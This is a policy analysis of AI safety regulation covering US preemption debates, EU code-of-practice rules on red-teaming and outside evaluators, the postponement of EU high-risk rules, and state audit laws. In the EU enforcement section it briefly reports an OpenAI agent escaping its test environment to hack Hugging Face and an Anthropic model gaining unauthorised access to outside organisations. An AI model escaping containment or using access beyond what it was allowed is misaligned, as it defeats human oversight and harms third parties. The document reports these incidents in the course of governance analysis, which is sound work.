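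Congress could avoid the gap by starting the federal duty on the day it overrides the state laws. It could also set a deadline after which state laws would revive if no federal duty had begun. OpenAI and Google proposed neither safeguard. The federal testing they described was voluntary, so their plans could have removed the state duties without replacing them with binding ones.

The best argument for stopping state laws first is that companies would otherwise build systems to comply with rules that Congress is about to replace. This would be hardest for smaller companies. Carvão and colleagues report that the General Catalyst Institute, an investor's policy arm, made this point about start-ups in its submission. The argument is weaker for frontier safety laws such as SB 1047, which covered only very expensive models.

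OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year. Most bills never become law, and the count doesn't mean that any of them conflict. Neither OpenAI nor Google identified two conflicting bills when arguing for preemption.

Opponents of this order can also argue that differing state laws give companies a reason to want a federal one. Once Congress has removed the state laws, companies have less to gain from further legislation, and those that dislike binding duties can oppose each new bill.

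### The ten-year moratorium

Congress soon considered almost exactly this form of preemption. On 22 May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws aimed specifically at AI for ten years. The bill contained no federal safety duties to replace them.

Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium to fit Senate rules for budget bills, which require each provision to concern federal money. His version would have required states to suspend their AI laws if they wanted a share of a new $500 million fund.

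The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year moratorium. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Cruz's committee in May that he found it hard to imagine complying with fifty different sets of rules and that he wanted one light federal framework. He was supporting preemption in general and did not specifically endorse the moratorium.

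Anthropic opposed the moratorium. In a New York Times article on 5 June, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the proposal too blunt. He expected AI to change the world fundamentally within two years, so no forecast Congress could make would cover all ten years of the ban. He also objected that states would lose the power to act while there was no national policy to fall back on.

Amodei sympathised with the complaint about inconsistent state laws. He proposed that Congress require frontier developers to publish how they test their models and reduce severe risks, and he accepted that this federal standard could then replace state laws. He therefore disagreed with the other companies mainly about timing, since he wanted the federal requirement in place before the state requirements ended.

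The moratorium failed partly because it would also have blocked other kinds of AI law. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect state laws on children's online safety and on the use of musicians' voices and likenesses. On 29 June, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt such laws unless they placed an undue burden on AI. Blackburn withdrew from the deal the next day because she thought the exemptions were too weak. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against.

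Fewer senators opposed the ban than voted to remove it. Cruz himself voted for removal after the compromise collapsed, as did other Republicans who had been ready to accept some version of the ban. The vote is also weak evidence of what senators thought of audits or model testing, because the final dispute was over children and performers.

The administration published the Action Plan three weeks later. It recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related money. This was a weaker form of the pressure on states that the Senate had just rejected. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic welcomed the Plan's support for safety testing but called for transparency standards as a next step. Congress had not passed such standards by September, when California imposed its own through SB 53.

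## Red-teaming and outside evaluators in the EU code for general-purpose AI

The testing that OpenAI and Google wanted to keep voluntary in the United States was already a legal duty in the European Union. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them by attacking them. The Act does not require outsiders to take part. When independent experts drafted a code of practice explaining how developers could comply, a central dispute was whether outsiders should take part.

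### From the Act to the code

Article 55 of the Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

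The code's safety chapter sets out steps for meeting these general duties. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes the chapter as a guide to demonstrating compliance, but not as conclusive evidence of it.

Before releasing a model, a developer that follows the code works out how the model could contribute to four kinds of harm: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, manipulation of whole populations or powerful people, and loss of human control over the model. It must also consider other risks, such as discrimination and child sexual abuse material. It then tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable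 under criteria in its safety framework. If it is not, the developer must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. The developer sends the results to the AI Office, the European Commission unit that enforces these rules, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

The code lists red-teaming as an example of a testing method, alongside benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. A developer could therefore use other methods for a particular risk, but it can't avoid adversarial testing altogether. Its testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. They must also check whether the safeguards withstand jailbreaking (prompts written to get around them) and fine-tuning attacks (further training meant to remove them). Samwald and colleagues consider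 at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

### How the evaluator clause changed

Under the first draft, from November 2024, developers would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*. The testers could come from the AI Office or other outside bodies.

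The second draft followed on 19 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It called for outside evaluators to have "grey-box" and "white-box" access, meaning they could see some or all of a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Developers would also have had to give evaluators broad access after release.

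A group of AI developers argued in a confidential joint letter, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, that mandatory outside assessment went beyond the Act and that giving evaluators deep access would create security weaknesses and expose trade secrets. They called the access requirements a "red line" and wanted evaluators to work only through an API, the programming interface that ordinary business customers use. They also wanted to stop evaluators from publishing results. The letter, now in the German parliament's lobby register, does not name the companies, so it doesn't show whether they later signed the code.

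The companies objected to repeating evaluations every six months and to describing every test and result in their technical documentation, but not to adversarial testing itself. They preferred to give a general statement instead of the detailed descriptions. Both objections matter for red-teaming, because new attacks can appear after a release, and a regulator with only a general statement would know little about how hard the testers had tried.

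Opinion of the code's burden was more favourable outside the companies. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage judged even the most demanding requirements mostly feasible for big companies, though he had concerns about the draft.

The third draft appeared on 11 March 2025. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) says it narrowed third-party evaluations, with a grace period until November 2025, and dropped the earlier drafts' detailed performance indicators. Industry still wanted outside assessment to be voluntary. An unsigned submission in the same lobby register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, cites Recital 114 of the Act, which lets developers choose internal or external testing. It adds that the science of evaluation is young, that few outsiders can assess these risks, and that there are no agreed criteria for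 judging whether an outside test is valid.

The final text of July 2025 kept outside evaluation as a requirement but met several of industry's other requests at least partly.

| Industry request | Final text |
|---|---|
| Make outside evaluation optional | Requires it before release, with two exemptions |
| Limit it to models that add to the risk from those already on the market | Exempts models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model |
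| Limit it to developers without enough expertise of their own | Requires outside tests in addition to internal ones |
| Limit it to cases where the developer can find qualified assessors | Exempts a developer whose search fails |
| Restrict evaluators to an API | Allows deeper access where appropriate, including to versions with the fewest safeguards |
| Stop evaluators from publishing results | Normally lets a developer delay publication by 30 business days at most |
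| Drop the six-monthly check on whether a developer follows its framework, or make it yearly | Requires a yearly check by the developer, or an earlier one if problems emerge |

These matches don't prove that industry pressure produced the changes. The letter on the second draft, for example, puts the conditions about added risk and missing expertise in quotation marks, and they seem to come from the draft. So the drafters may have considered an exemption for less risky models before the companies asked for one.

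Under the final code, outside evaluators test the model, while the developer checks its own compliance with its framework. The code does not require a third party to audit that compliance.

### How strong were the objections?

The argument about scope was legally sound, because the Act does not require outside testing. Supporters of the clause could answer that the Act demands state-of-the-art evaluation, and that leading developers already used outside evaluators. A company that thought the code went too far could decline to sign it and show compliance with the Act by other means.

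The security argument deserves some weight too, because every additional person with deep access is another possible route for theft. But if evaluators have only API access and a model refuses to help design a pathogen, they can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has only learned to refuse. They can find out by testing a "helpful-only" version, which has few or no trained refusals. The final code therefore allows access to such versions but requires evaluators to have security procedures and protect confidential information.

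The companies complained about burdens and limited resources, but neither submission includes a cost figure or an estimate of how long an outside evaluation would delay a release. The drafters therefore had little to weigh against the benefits.

The claim that evaluators are scarce has better support. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published shortly after the final code, also found that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments, and that assessors design their studies differently because no technical standards exist. Brundage and colleagues agree with the developers that standards are lacking.

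If investment could end the shortage of evaluators, the shortage is a better reason for a later start or a temporary exemption than for making outside evaluation permanently optional, which both submissions requested. The final code deals with the shortage release by release, so a developer that finds no qualified evaluator this year must search again for its next model that needs one. The duty can then take fuller effect as the number of evaluators grows, without lawmakers having to guess which year it should start.

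### When a developer can do without an outside evaluator

Suppose a company has sold a chatbot model, A, since March 2025 and now wants to release a cheaper model, B. It can skip outside evaluation of B for a particular risk if B is similarly safe to A, or safer, on that risk.

The company must first establish that model A can serve as a safe reference model. A model can qualify if it was on the market before the code was published on 10 July 2025, or if it has gone through the full risk assessment and the AI Office has received the report on it. The company must also know enough about the model's design and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

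The company then compares model B with model A. If B scores no higher on relevant biology benchmarks, has the same safeguards and creates no new way to help someone build a biological weapon, the company can assess B's biological risk without outside evaluators. It still has to explain the comparison in its report to the AI Office.

If B can also run commands on a computer and A can't, the exemption may not apply to cyber risk, because the new ability could create a materially different route to harm even if B's benchmark scores are no higher than A's. The company would then need an outside evaluator for cyber risk but not for biological risk.

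The other exemption applies when no qualified evaluator is available. A company may go ahead without an outside evaluator if it can't appoint one despite starting its search early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifying the evaluators it identifies. It must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 had no such exemption.

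Both exemptions depend heavily on the company's own judgement, since it chooses the reference model, runs the comparison and decides which applicants are qualified. The rule for older models is especially generous, because a company can skip outside testing of a new model by comparing it with one that never went through the code's risk assessment. Companies developing more capable models will find the first exemption harder to use, because a model that scores clearly higher than its predecessors on a dangerous skill doesn't qualify for this exemption for that risk.

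After releasing a model, a developer must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. The developer must not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and follow its disclosure procedure.

### Who signed

In April 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 28 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Most signatories are smaller companies, and the safety chapter matters only to the few developers whose models carry systemic risk.

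xAI signed the safety chapter alone, so it must show compliance with the Act's transparency and copyright duties in other ways. Its choice suggests that the outside-evaluator clause was not its main objection to the code.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He also warned that it would hold back frontier AI in Europe and the European companies that build on it. The unnamed companies had made the same complaint about the scope of the second draft.

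Meta refused to sign the code, so it can still argue that internal testing satisfies Article 55, but it remains bound by the Act. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the Commission also draws on the code when it assesses the methods of developers that haven't signed.

OpenAI soon began citing the code to other governments, as in its August 2025 letter to Newsom. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI's later governance framework refers to both the code and California's law.

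### Start dates and enforcement

The Act's duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The final version of the code was due on 2 May 2025, according to LexisNexis, but it appeared on 10 July, just over three weeks before the duties began. If the start date had depended on the code's publication, the duties would have been delayed too. Because the Act fixed the date, developers had little time to study the final text, though they could not be fined for another year after the duties began and the drafts had shown them most of what was coming. The European companies behind that summer's "stop the clock" letter still asked the EU to postpone these duties along with others in the Act.

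Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models for its own tests and order developers to reduce risks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, describes the Office's approach before that date as very cooperative.

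The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Office asked some of the most advanced developers about security, how much access they gave outside evaluators and what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

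Two incidents that summer made these questions more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office sent both companies requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. A Commission spokesman nevertheless said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

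In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how they had changed their risk assessments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also reports on an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers calling for full enforcement, up to fines and removal from the market. The signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The AI Office could then test a developer's claim that a new model is similarly safe to an old one.

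The Commission has so far interpreted the code instead of revising it. In October 2026, it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report with a checklist for deciding who inside a company should be responsible for managing systemic risk. The report leaves the July 2025 rules on outside evaluators unchanged.

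## The postponement of the EU's rules for high-risk AI

The EU postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, whose developers were due to meet a long list of safety duties from 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before that deadline, and moved the start to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The EU had kept its start date for general-purpose models, although the code of practice appeared only weeks before it.

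### What counts as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI, such as education, critical infrastructure and access to essential services. A system with one of these uses is high-risk if it poses a significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex I lists EU safety laws for products such as machinery and medical devices. AI is also high-risk if it is a safety component in a product that is covered by these laws and needs an outside assessment.

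Estimates of how many companies this affects vary. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) cites a Commission estimate of 5 to 15% of European AI providers and a survey by the German AI Association and partners that found 33%.

A company that sells software for ranking university applicants would have to manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, explain the system to customers, and let a person oversee it. The software would also have to be accurate, robust and secure. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, explains that before selling the software, the company would also need a quality management system and a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements. Some assessments require a notified body, a private organisation authorised to certify products, but among the uses in Annex III this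 currently applies only to biometric systems.

The Act describes these duties in general terms and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If a company follows the standards, authorities must presume that it complies, and the Commission notes that the authorities then have the burden of proving otherwise. Companies can also comply without using the standards.

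### The "clock-stop" letter and the reply

On 3 July 2025, European business leaders published an open letter asking the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on the Act. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a campaign led by the investment firm General Catalyst, lists 58 signatories on its website, including the heads of Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and the AI developer Mistral. Six signatories represent associations or the campaign itself. Early reports gave lower numbers. SiliconANGLE's *Europe's biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU's landmark AI Act* (2025) counted 44 companies, and RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* listed 50 organisations.

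The signatories wanted the pause to give companies time to comply, since guidelines and standards were unfinished, and to give the EU time to simplify the rules. They were therefore asking for changes to the duties as well as a later start. The pause would also have covered general-purpose models, whose duties were a month away. The signatories gave no cost estimate and did not name any standard they were waiting for.

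Poland, which then chaired meetings of EU governments, had already suggested in June that the rules be postponed, and the signatories welcomed "recent discussions" about postponement.

The Commission refused to delay the rules and insisted on the legal deadlines, according to ActuIA's *Stop the Clock*. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* described it as ruling out a general grace period only "at this stage". RCR Wireless reported that the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, had said she would decide by the end of August whether to pause the rules if standards and guidelines were not ready.

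On 9 July, 43 organisations and nine individuals replied publicly. They included the consumer organisation BEUC, Amnesty International and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups. In EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), they argued that there was no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary. They also feared that a limited amendment would grow, as they thought had happened when the EU simplified its corporate sustainability laws. They added that industry could hardly cite the late standards as a reason for delay when it was "mainly responsible" for them.

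### How late the standards were, and why

In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by 30 April 2025. Their joint committee planned about 35 standards. Kilian and colleagues checked its work programme in early 2025 and found that many votes would not take place until mid-2026 or later.

| Standard | Forecast date of vote | Months after the April 2025 deadline |
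|---|---|---|
| Managing bias | 3 June 2026 | 13 |
| Quality of datasets | 18 June 2026 | 14 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 July 2026 | 15 |
| Quality management | 29 July 2026 | 15 |
| Logging | 29 September 2026 | 17 |
| Risk management | 30 September 2026 | 17 |

The last two votes would have come almost two months after the first companies had to comply. The Commission would then have needed several more months to review and publish the standards. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, also found that standards and guidelines were progressing slowly. The campaign's main factual claim was therefore correct.

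The Commission's own timetable contributed to the delay. The Commission gave the standards bodies 23 months, although Kilian and colleagues report that a requested European standard takes a median of 28.5 months. It also requested the standards more than a year before the EU adopted the Act, so work began before the legal text was final.

The subject was also difficult. The committee could not simply adopt the existing international standard on AI risk, for example, because it deals with risks to an organisation rather than the risks to people that concern the Act. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, add that AI systems depend on their data and behave probabilistically, so the same system can respond differently to the same input. More than 300 experts from over 20 countries had to reach consensus on these issues. The Commission thought the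 committee was relying on too many standards.

Industry's share of the blame is harder to establish. Kilian and colleagues write that large companies dominate the standards committees, and that big American technology and consulting firms often make up the majority of participants. Most of the smaller companies they interviewed took part rarely or not at all. EDRi and its co-signatories therefore had good grounds for saying that industry heavily influenced the process. But they did not identify which companies had delayed which standards, and a company can supply most of a committee's experts without delaying its work.

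The clock-stop letter came from European businesses, many of them start-ups that may have had little say in the standards, so the companies that asked for the pause were not necessarily the ones that dominated the committees. A regulator weighing such a request would need attendance records and drafting histories to know whether the applicants had caused the delay they complained about.

### Did companies need the standards?

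Without harmonised standards, a company could still have shown that it complied with legal and technical expert opinions, though with less certainty. Kilian and colleagues warn that relying on such opinions is expensive, especially for small companies. The Commission could also have written "common specifications", official substitutes for the standards, but generally only after the standards bodies had missed their deadline.

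The time companies needed is also disputed. Most of the companies Kilian and colleagues interviewed thought the August 2026 deadline impractical, and estimated that implementing even one standard usually takes 12 months. *Making digital regulation work*, an article about the same study on the OECD's AI policy site, gives a range of 6 to 12 months. Some established companies, particularly medical device makers, were more confident because they already worked under strict rules. Some growing start-ups had been preparing since mid-2023, using the standards they expected.

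Kilian and colleagues recommended a delay of at least 12 months. The clock-stop campaign wanted 24 months, as did the German technology association Bitkom in *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*. The study and the campaign were connected. Robert Kilian signed the clock-stop letter for the German AI Association, one of his co-authors worked for General Catalyst's policy institute, and the interviewed companies included Mistral and Langdock, whose leaders also signed. These connections are a reason for caution about the interviewees' estimates, but they don't undermine the dates in the committee's work programme, which anyone could check.

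### From a conditional start to fixed dates

The European Commission changed its position within five months. In October 2025, EU heads of government called for simpler digital rules, according to the Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). On 19 November, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. It blamed late standards, but also missing guidance and delays in appointing national authorities and conformity assessment bodies, which were failures of governments and of the Commission itself.

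The proposal tied the start of the duties to a Commission decision that enough standards, common specifications or guidelines were available. The duties would apply six months after that decision for the uses in Annex III and 12 months after it for the products in Annex I. Even without a decision, they would apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively at the latest.

A Commission decision on 1 March 2027 would have started the duties for the university software on 1 September. A decision after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference, because the long-stop date would have come first. Cooley's *Proposed 'Digital Omnibus on AI' Will Impact Businesses' AI Compliance Roadmaps* pointed out that the proposal had no clear test of whether the available support was adequate.

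SMEunited, which represents small companies, welcomed the idea that its members could wait for clear rules and tools before starting work, according to EUbusiness's *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness* (2025).

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), argued that six months was too short for the technical work involved and that companies could not plan around an unknown date. Firms might even face several unknown deadlines, because the Commission intended to publish its guidelines in stages. AFME asked for the rules to start on a fixed date, 2 December 2027, with a timetable for the standards and guidelines.

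AFME's preferred date, December 2027, was the latest the Commission had proposed, so AFME's members would have gained certainty without losing any time to prepare. AFME also wanted a further extension if the standards and guidelines were not finished by the end of 2026. Its "fixed" date would therefore have protected companies from an earlier start without guaranteeing the public that the duties would begin on that date.

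A fixed date would also stop companies on the standards committee from gaining time by working slowly, an advantage that AFME did not mention.

In March 2026, nearly 50 trade associations asked the EU to pass the delay as a separate law. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) cited the EU's postponement of sustainability reporting, which the Parliament had approved within about five weeks of the Commission's proposal. The associations also wanted AI in products with their own safety laws to come under those laws instead of directly under the AI Act.

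Legislators kept everything in one package. The Parliament adopted its position on 26 March and began negotiating with governments the same day, according to the Jacques Delors Centre. Mondaq (2026) reports that the negotiators missed their late-April target because they disagreed about the product list in Annex I. Governments gave final approval on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. Companies preparing for 2 August therefore did not have a final answer until about five weeks before that date.

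| Version | Uses in Annex III | Products in Annex I |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Clock-stop letter, July 2025 | Two years later | Not stated separately |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Six months after a Commission decision; 2 December 2027 at the latest | 12 months after a Commission decision; 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| AFME, January 2026 | 2 December 2027, with a possible extension | Not addressed |
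| Amendment in force, July 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), removed the condition and made the long-stop dates the start dates. The delay is 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for products, less than the campaign had sought. The law requires the Commission to have standards and other support ready in time, but provides no automatic extension if they are not ready.

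Some systems will get much longer to comply. If a company sells the first unit of its university software in November 2027, it can keep selling that version without meeting the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This exemption was already in the proposal, and Cooley expected it to encourage companies to launch products before the deadline. The proposal would still have required systems intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030.

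The amendment also weakened some of the rules, as some had feared a delay would. Legislators narrowed the definition of a safety component. They moved AI in machinery out of the Act's direct requirements, although the Commission must add equivalent protections to the machinery law by August 2028. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

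The German AI Association, in KIBV (2026), listed the proposal to stop registering systems exempted from the high-risk category among the amendments that met its requests. Industry did not get this change, because the Parliament and governments restored the registration duty, though they required fewer details. Amnesty International's *Open Letter* welcomed the duty's return during the negotiations but objected that the public would not learn why a company considered its system exempt.

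### Testing the cost figures

In their March 2026 letter, the trade associations estimated what the Act would cost small and medium-sized companies, which the clock-stop letter did not do. They said complying would initially cost up to €319,000 for a high-risk system, plus up to €150,000 a year. They added that "further studies" showed initial costs of €600,000, enough to reduce a small company's profits by 30 to 40%.

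| Figure | Source named in the letter | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| €319,000 at the start | The Commission's 2021 impact assessment | An upper estimate, made three years before the EU adopted the Act |
| €150,000 a year | "The Commission's own analysis", with no separate reference | Also an upper estimate, with no stated assumptions |
| €600,000 at the start | Kilian and colleagues | The study does not give this total |
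| 30–40% of profits | "Further studies" | The study named in the footnote has no such figure |

The first two figures may be reasonable upper limits, but they don't show what a typical company would pay. The associations did not say how large the company was or whether it already had a quality management system. Both could change the cost considerably. For example, a maker of medical devices may already have much of what the AI Act requires.

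The €600,000 figure has much weaker support. In a footnote, the associations listed three components from Kilian and colleagues: about €100,000 a year for compliance staff, more than €200,000 for outside certification, and 10 to 20% of managers' time. Adding the first two to the Commission's €319,000 would give roughly €619,000. The associations may have reached their total this way, but they did not show the calculation. If the Commission's estimate already included some staff or certification costs, this method would count them twice.

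The cost components also come from different companies. The certification estimate is from a medical technology company, and legal technology companies reported total costs of €200,000 to €300,000 a year. All these figures are forecasts from a study of 23 organisations, including some defence companies largely outside the Act's scope. The staff cost recurs every year, so it is not only an initial cost.

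In their summary, Kilian and colleagues put the cost of compliance at €100,000 to €300,000 a year. They write that such costs "might seem reasonable" for providers of high-risk systems, a judgement the trade associations left out, and they worry more about companies that adopt the same measures voluntarily.

A company would need an annual profit of between €1.5 million and €2 million for €600,000 to equal 30 to 40% of it. A start-up that makes no profit would have to pay from its investors' money. A more profitable company would lose a much smaller share of its profit. Spreading the initial cost over several years would reduce the effect on any one year's profit.

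Even if the figures were right, they would not show the total saving from a delay. At €150,000 a year, a 16-month postponement saves a small company up to €200,000 in running costs. It only delays the initial cost, unless the finished standards make compliance cheaper. The associations did not estimate how much the standards would save, though that saving was the most relevant to their request.

The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) forecast savings of up to €5 billion by 2029, but from a package that covered data, privacy and cybersecurity rules as well as AI. The German AI Association cited this total in its paper on the AI amendment as a sign of the scale of the problem, without separating out the AI Act's share.

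### Why the nudification ban came sooner

The same amendment added a ban to the Act. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell or use an AI system to create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. Companies had just over four months to prepare for the ban after the amendment entered into force. Developers of high-risk systems for Annex III uses will have had 40 months between the Act's entry into force and the start of their duties.

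The ban covers "nudification" apps, which are made to undress people in photographs. It also covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and the developer has not taken "reasonable and adequate" safety measures. Developers may still build models that can make nude images, and the law does not punish accidental results.

Legislators justified the ban by pointing to harm already taking place. They described non-consensual intimate images as sexual violence, particularly against women, and found an "urgent need" to prohibit the apps. Victims can often see what someone has done to them, whereas a university applicant rejected by biased software may never find out about the bias. This difference may explain some of the political urgency, but it does not show that the harm to the applicant, which can also be serious, matters less.

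Some of the companies concerned can also comply more easily. The maker of a nudification app can obey the law by withdrawing the product, which requires no quality management system or outside assessor. High-risk systems usually have a legitimate purpose, and the EU wants companies to keep selling them with better safeguards.

That explanation is weaker for general image generators, whose developers have to judge which safeguards are adequate. Legislators listed possible measures in the amendment, including filtering, training models to refuse, and detecting abuse, rather than waiting for a harmonised standard, and they expect developers to keep up with the state of the art. Developers of high-risk systems could have worked from similar guidance, although their duties cover many more kinds of risk.

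Politics probably mattered as well. Neither the clock-stop letter nor the trade associations' March 2026 letter mentions nudification, and few established companies would want to defend it in public. The high-risk duties affected banks, manufacturers, hospital suppliers and software companies, whose associations were ready to argue for more time.

Legislators could have divided the high-risk duties in a similar way, for example by requiring technical documentation and basic logs from August 2026 and postponing tests of accuracy and robustness until standards were available. That would have created more deadlines, which AFME had complained about, and companies might have had to redo some of the early work. Legislators did treat the labelling of AI-generated content separately. Stephenson Harwood's *The "Digital Omnibus" on AI* (2026) notes that the Act's core transparency duties still began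 on 2 August 2026. For generative systems already on the market, the Commission had proposed six extra months to add machine-readable marks, and legislators cut this to four.

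## State audit laws: New York, Illinois, California and Massachusetts

In July 2026, the same month the EU postponed its high-risk rules, Illinois enacted its audit law and the Massachusetts Senate voted for a stricter audit requirement. New York had already passed a safety law that did not require audits. California soon passed rules for auditors, but did not require any developer to hire one. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois audit requirement, then disagreed about the Massachusetts bill.

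### New York's RAISE Act

Accounts of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act differ on the history of its audit requirement. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights writes that the state passed the requirement and later removed it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* mentions it only in the bill as introduced, which would have required large developers to hire outside auditors and report to the attorney general every year. Both agree that the final law has no audit requirement, and its text confirms this.

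Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite much of it to match California's law, according to City & State New York (2025). She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires a large developer's safety framework to describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The developer must also disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement with each new model. The attorney general can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but failing to hire an auditor is not a listed violation.

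The sponsor's summary, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, lists the use of third parties among the subjects that developers' plans must cover. A quick reader could mistake this for a requirement to use them, which may explain some of the confusion.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, blames OpenAI for weakening the act. He told Politico, in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, that the company had pressed Hochul to align it with California's law. In the same article, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said his team had been particularly successful in shaping both states' laws through their governors. Neither statement shows that OpenAI had the audit requirement removed. If the requirement was only in the bill as introduced, legislators dropped it before Hochul began her rewrite.

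### What the Illinois law requires

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Akerman, a law firm, estimates that perhaps a dozen companies meet both tests.

Each of these companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must cover ten subjects, including how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The framework deals only with catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An incident counts only if the model contributes by giving expert help with a weapon of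 mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

Every year, an outside auditor conducts a procedural audit of whether the company has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks, public statements and reports about new models. If the company skipped a test it had promised, the auditor would report the deviation, the company's explanation and any recommendations. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework.

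The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor may see all material reasonably necessary for the work. To protect secrets, the company can require the auditor to read documents on company premises and can restrict note-taking.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a copy of it. The company may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the copy, but must explain what kinds of material it removed. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also get the redacted copy, so they may be unable to tell whether the company has hidden something important.

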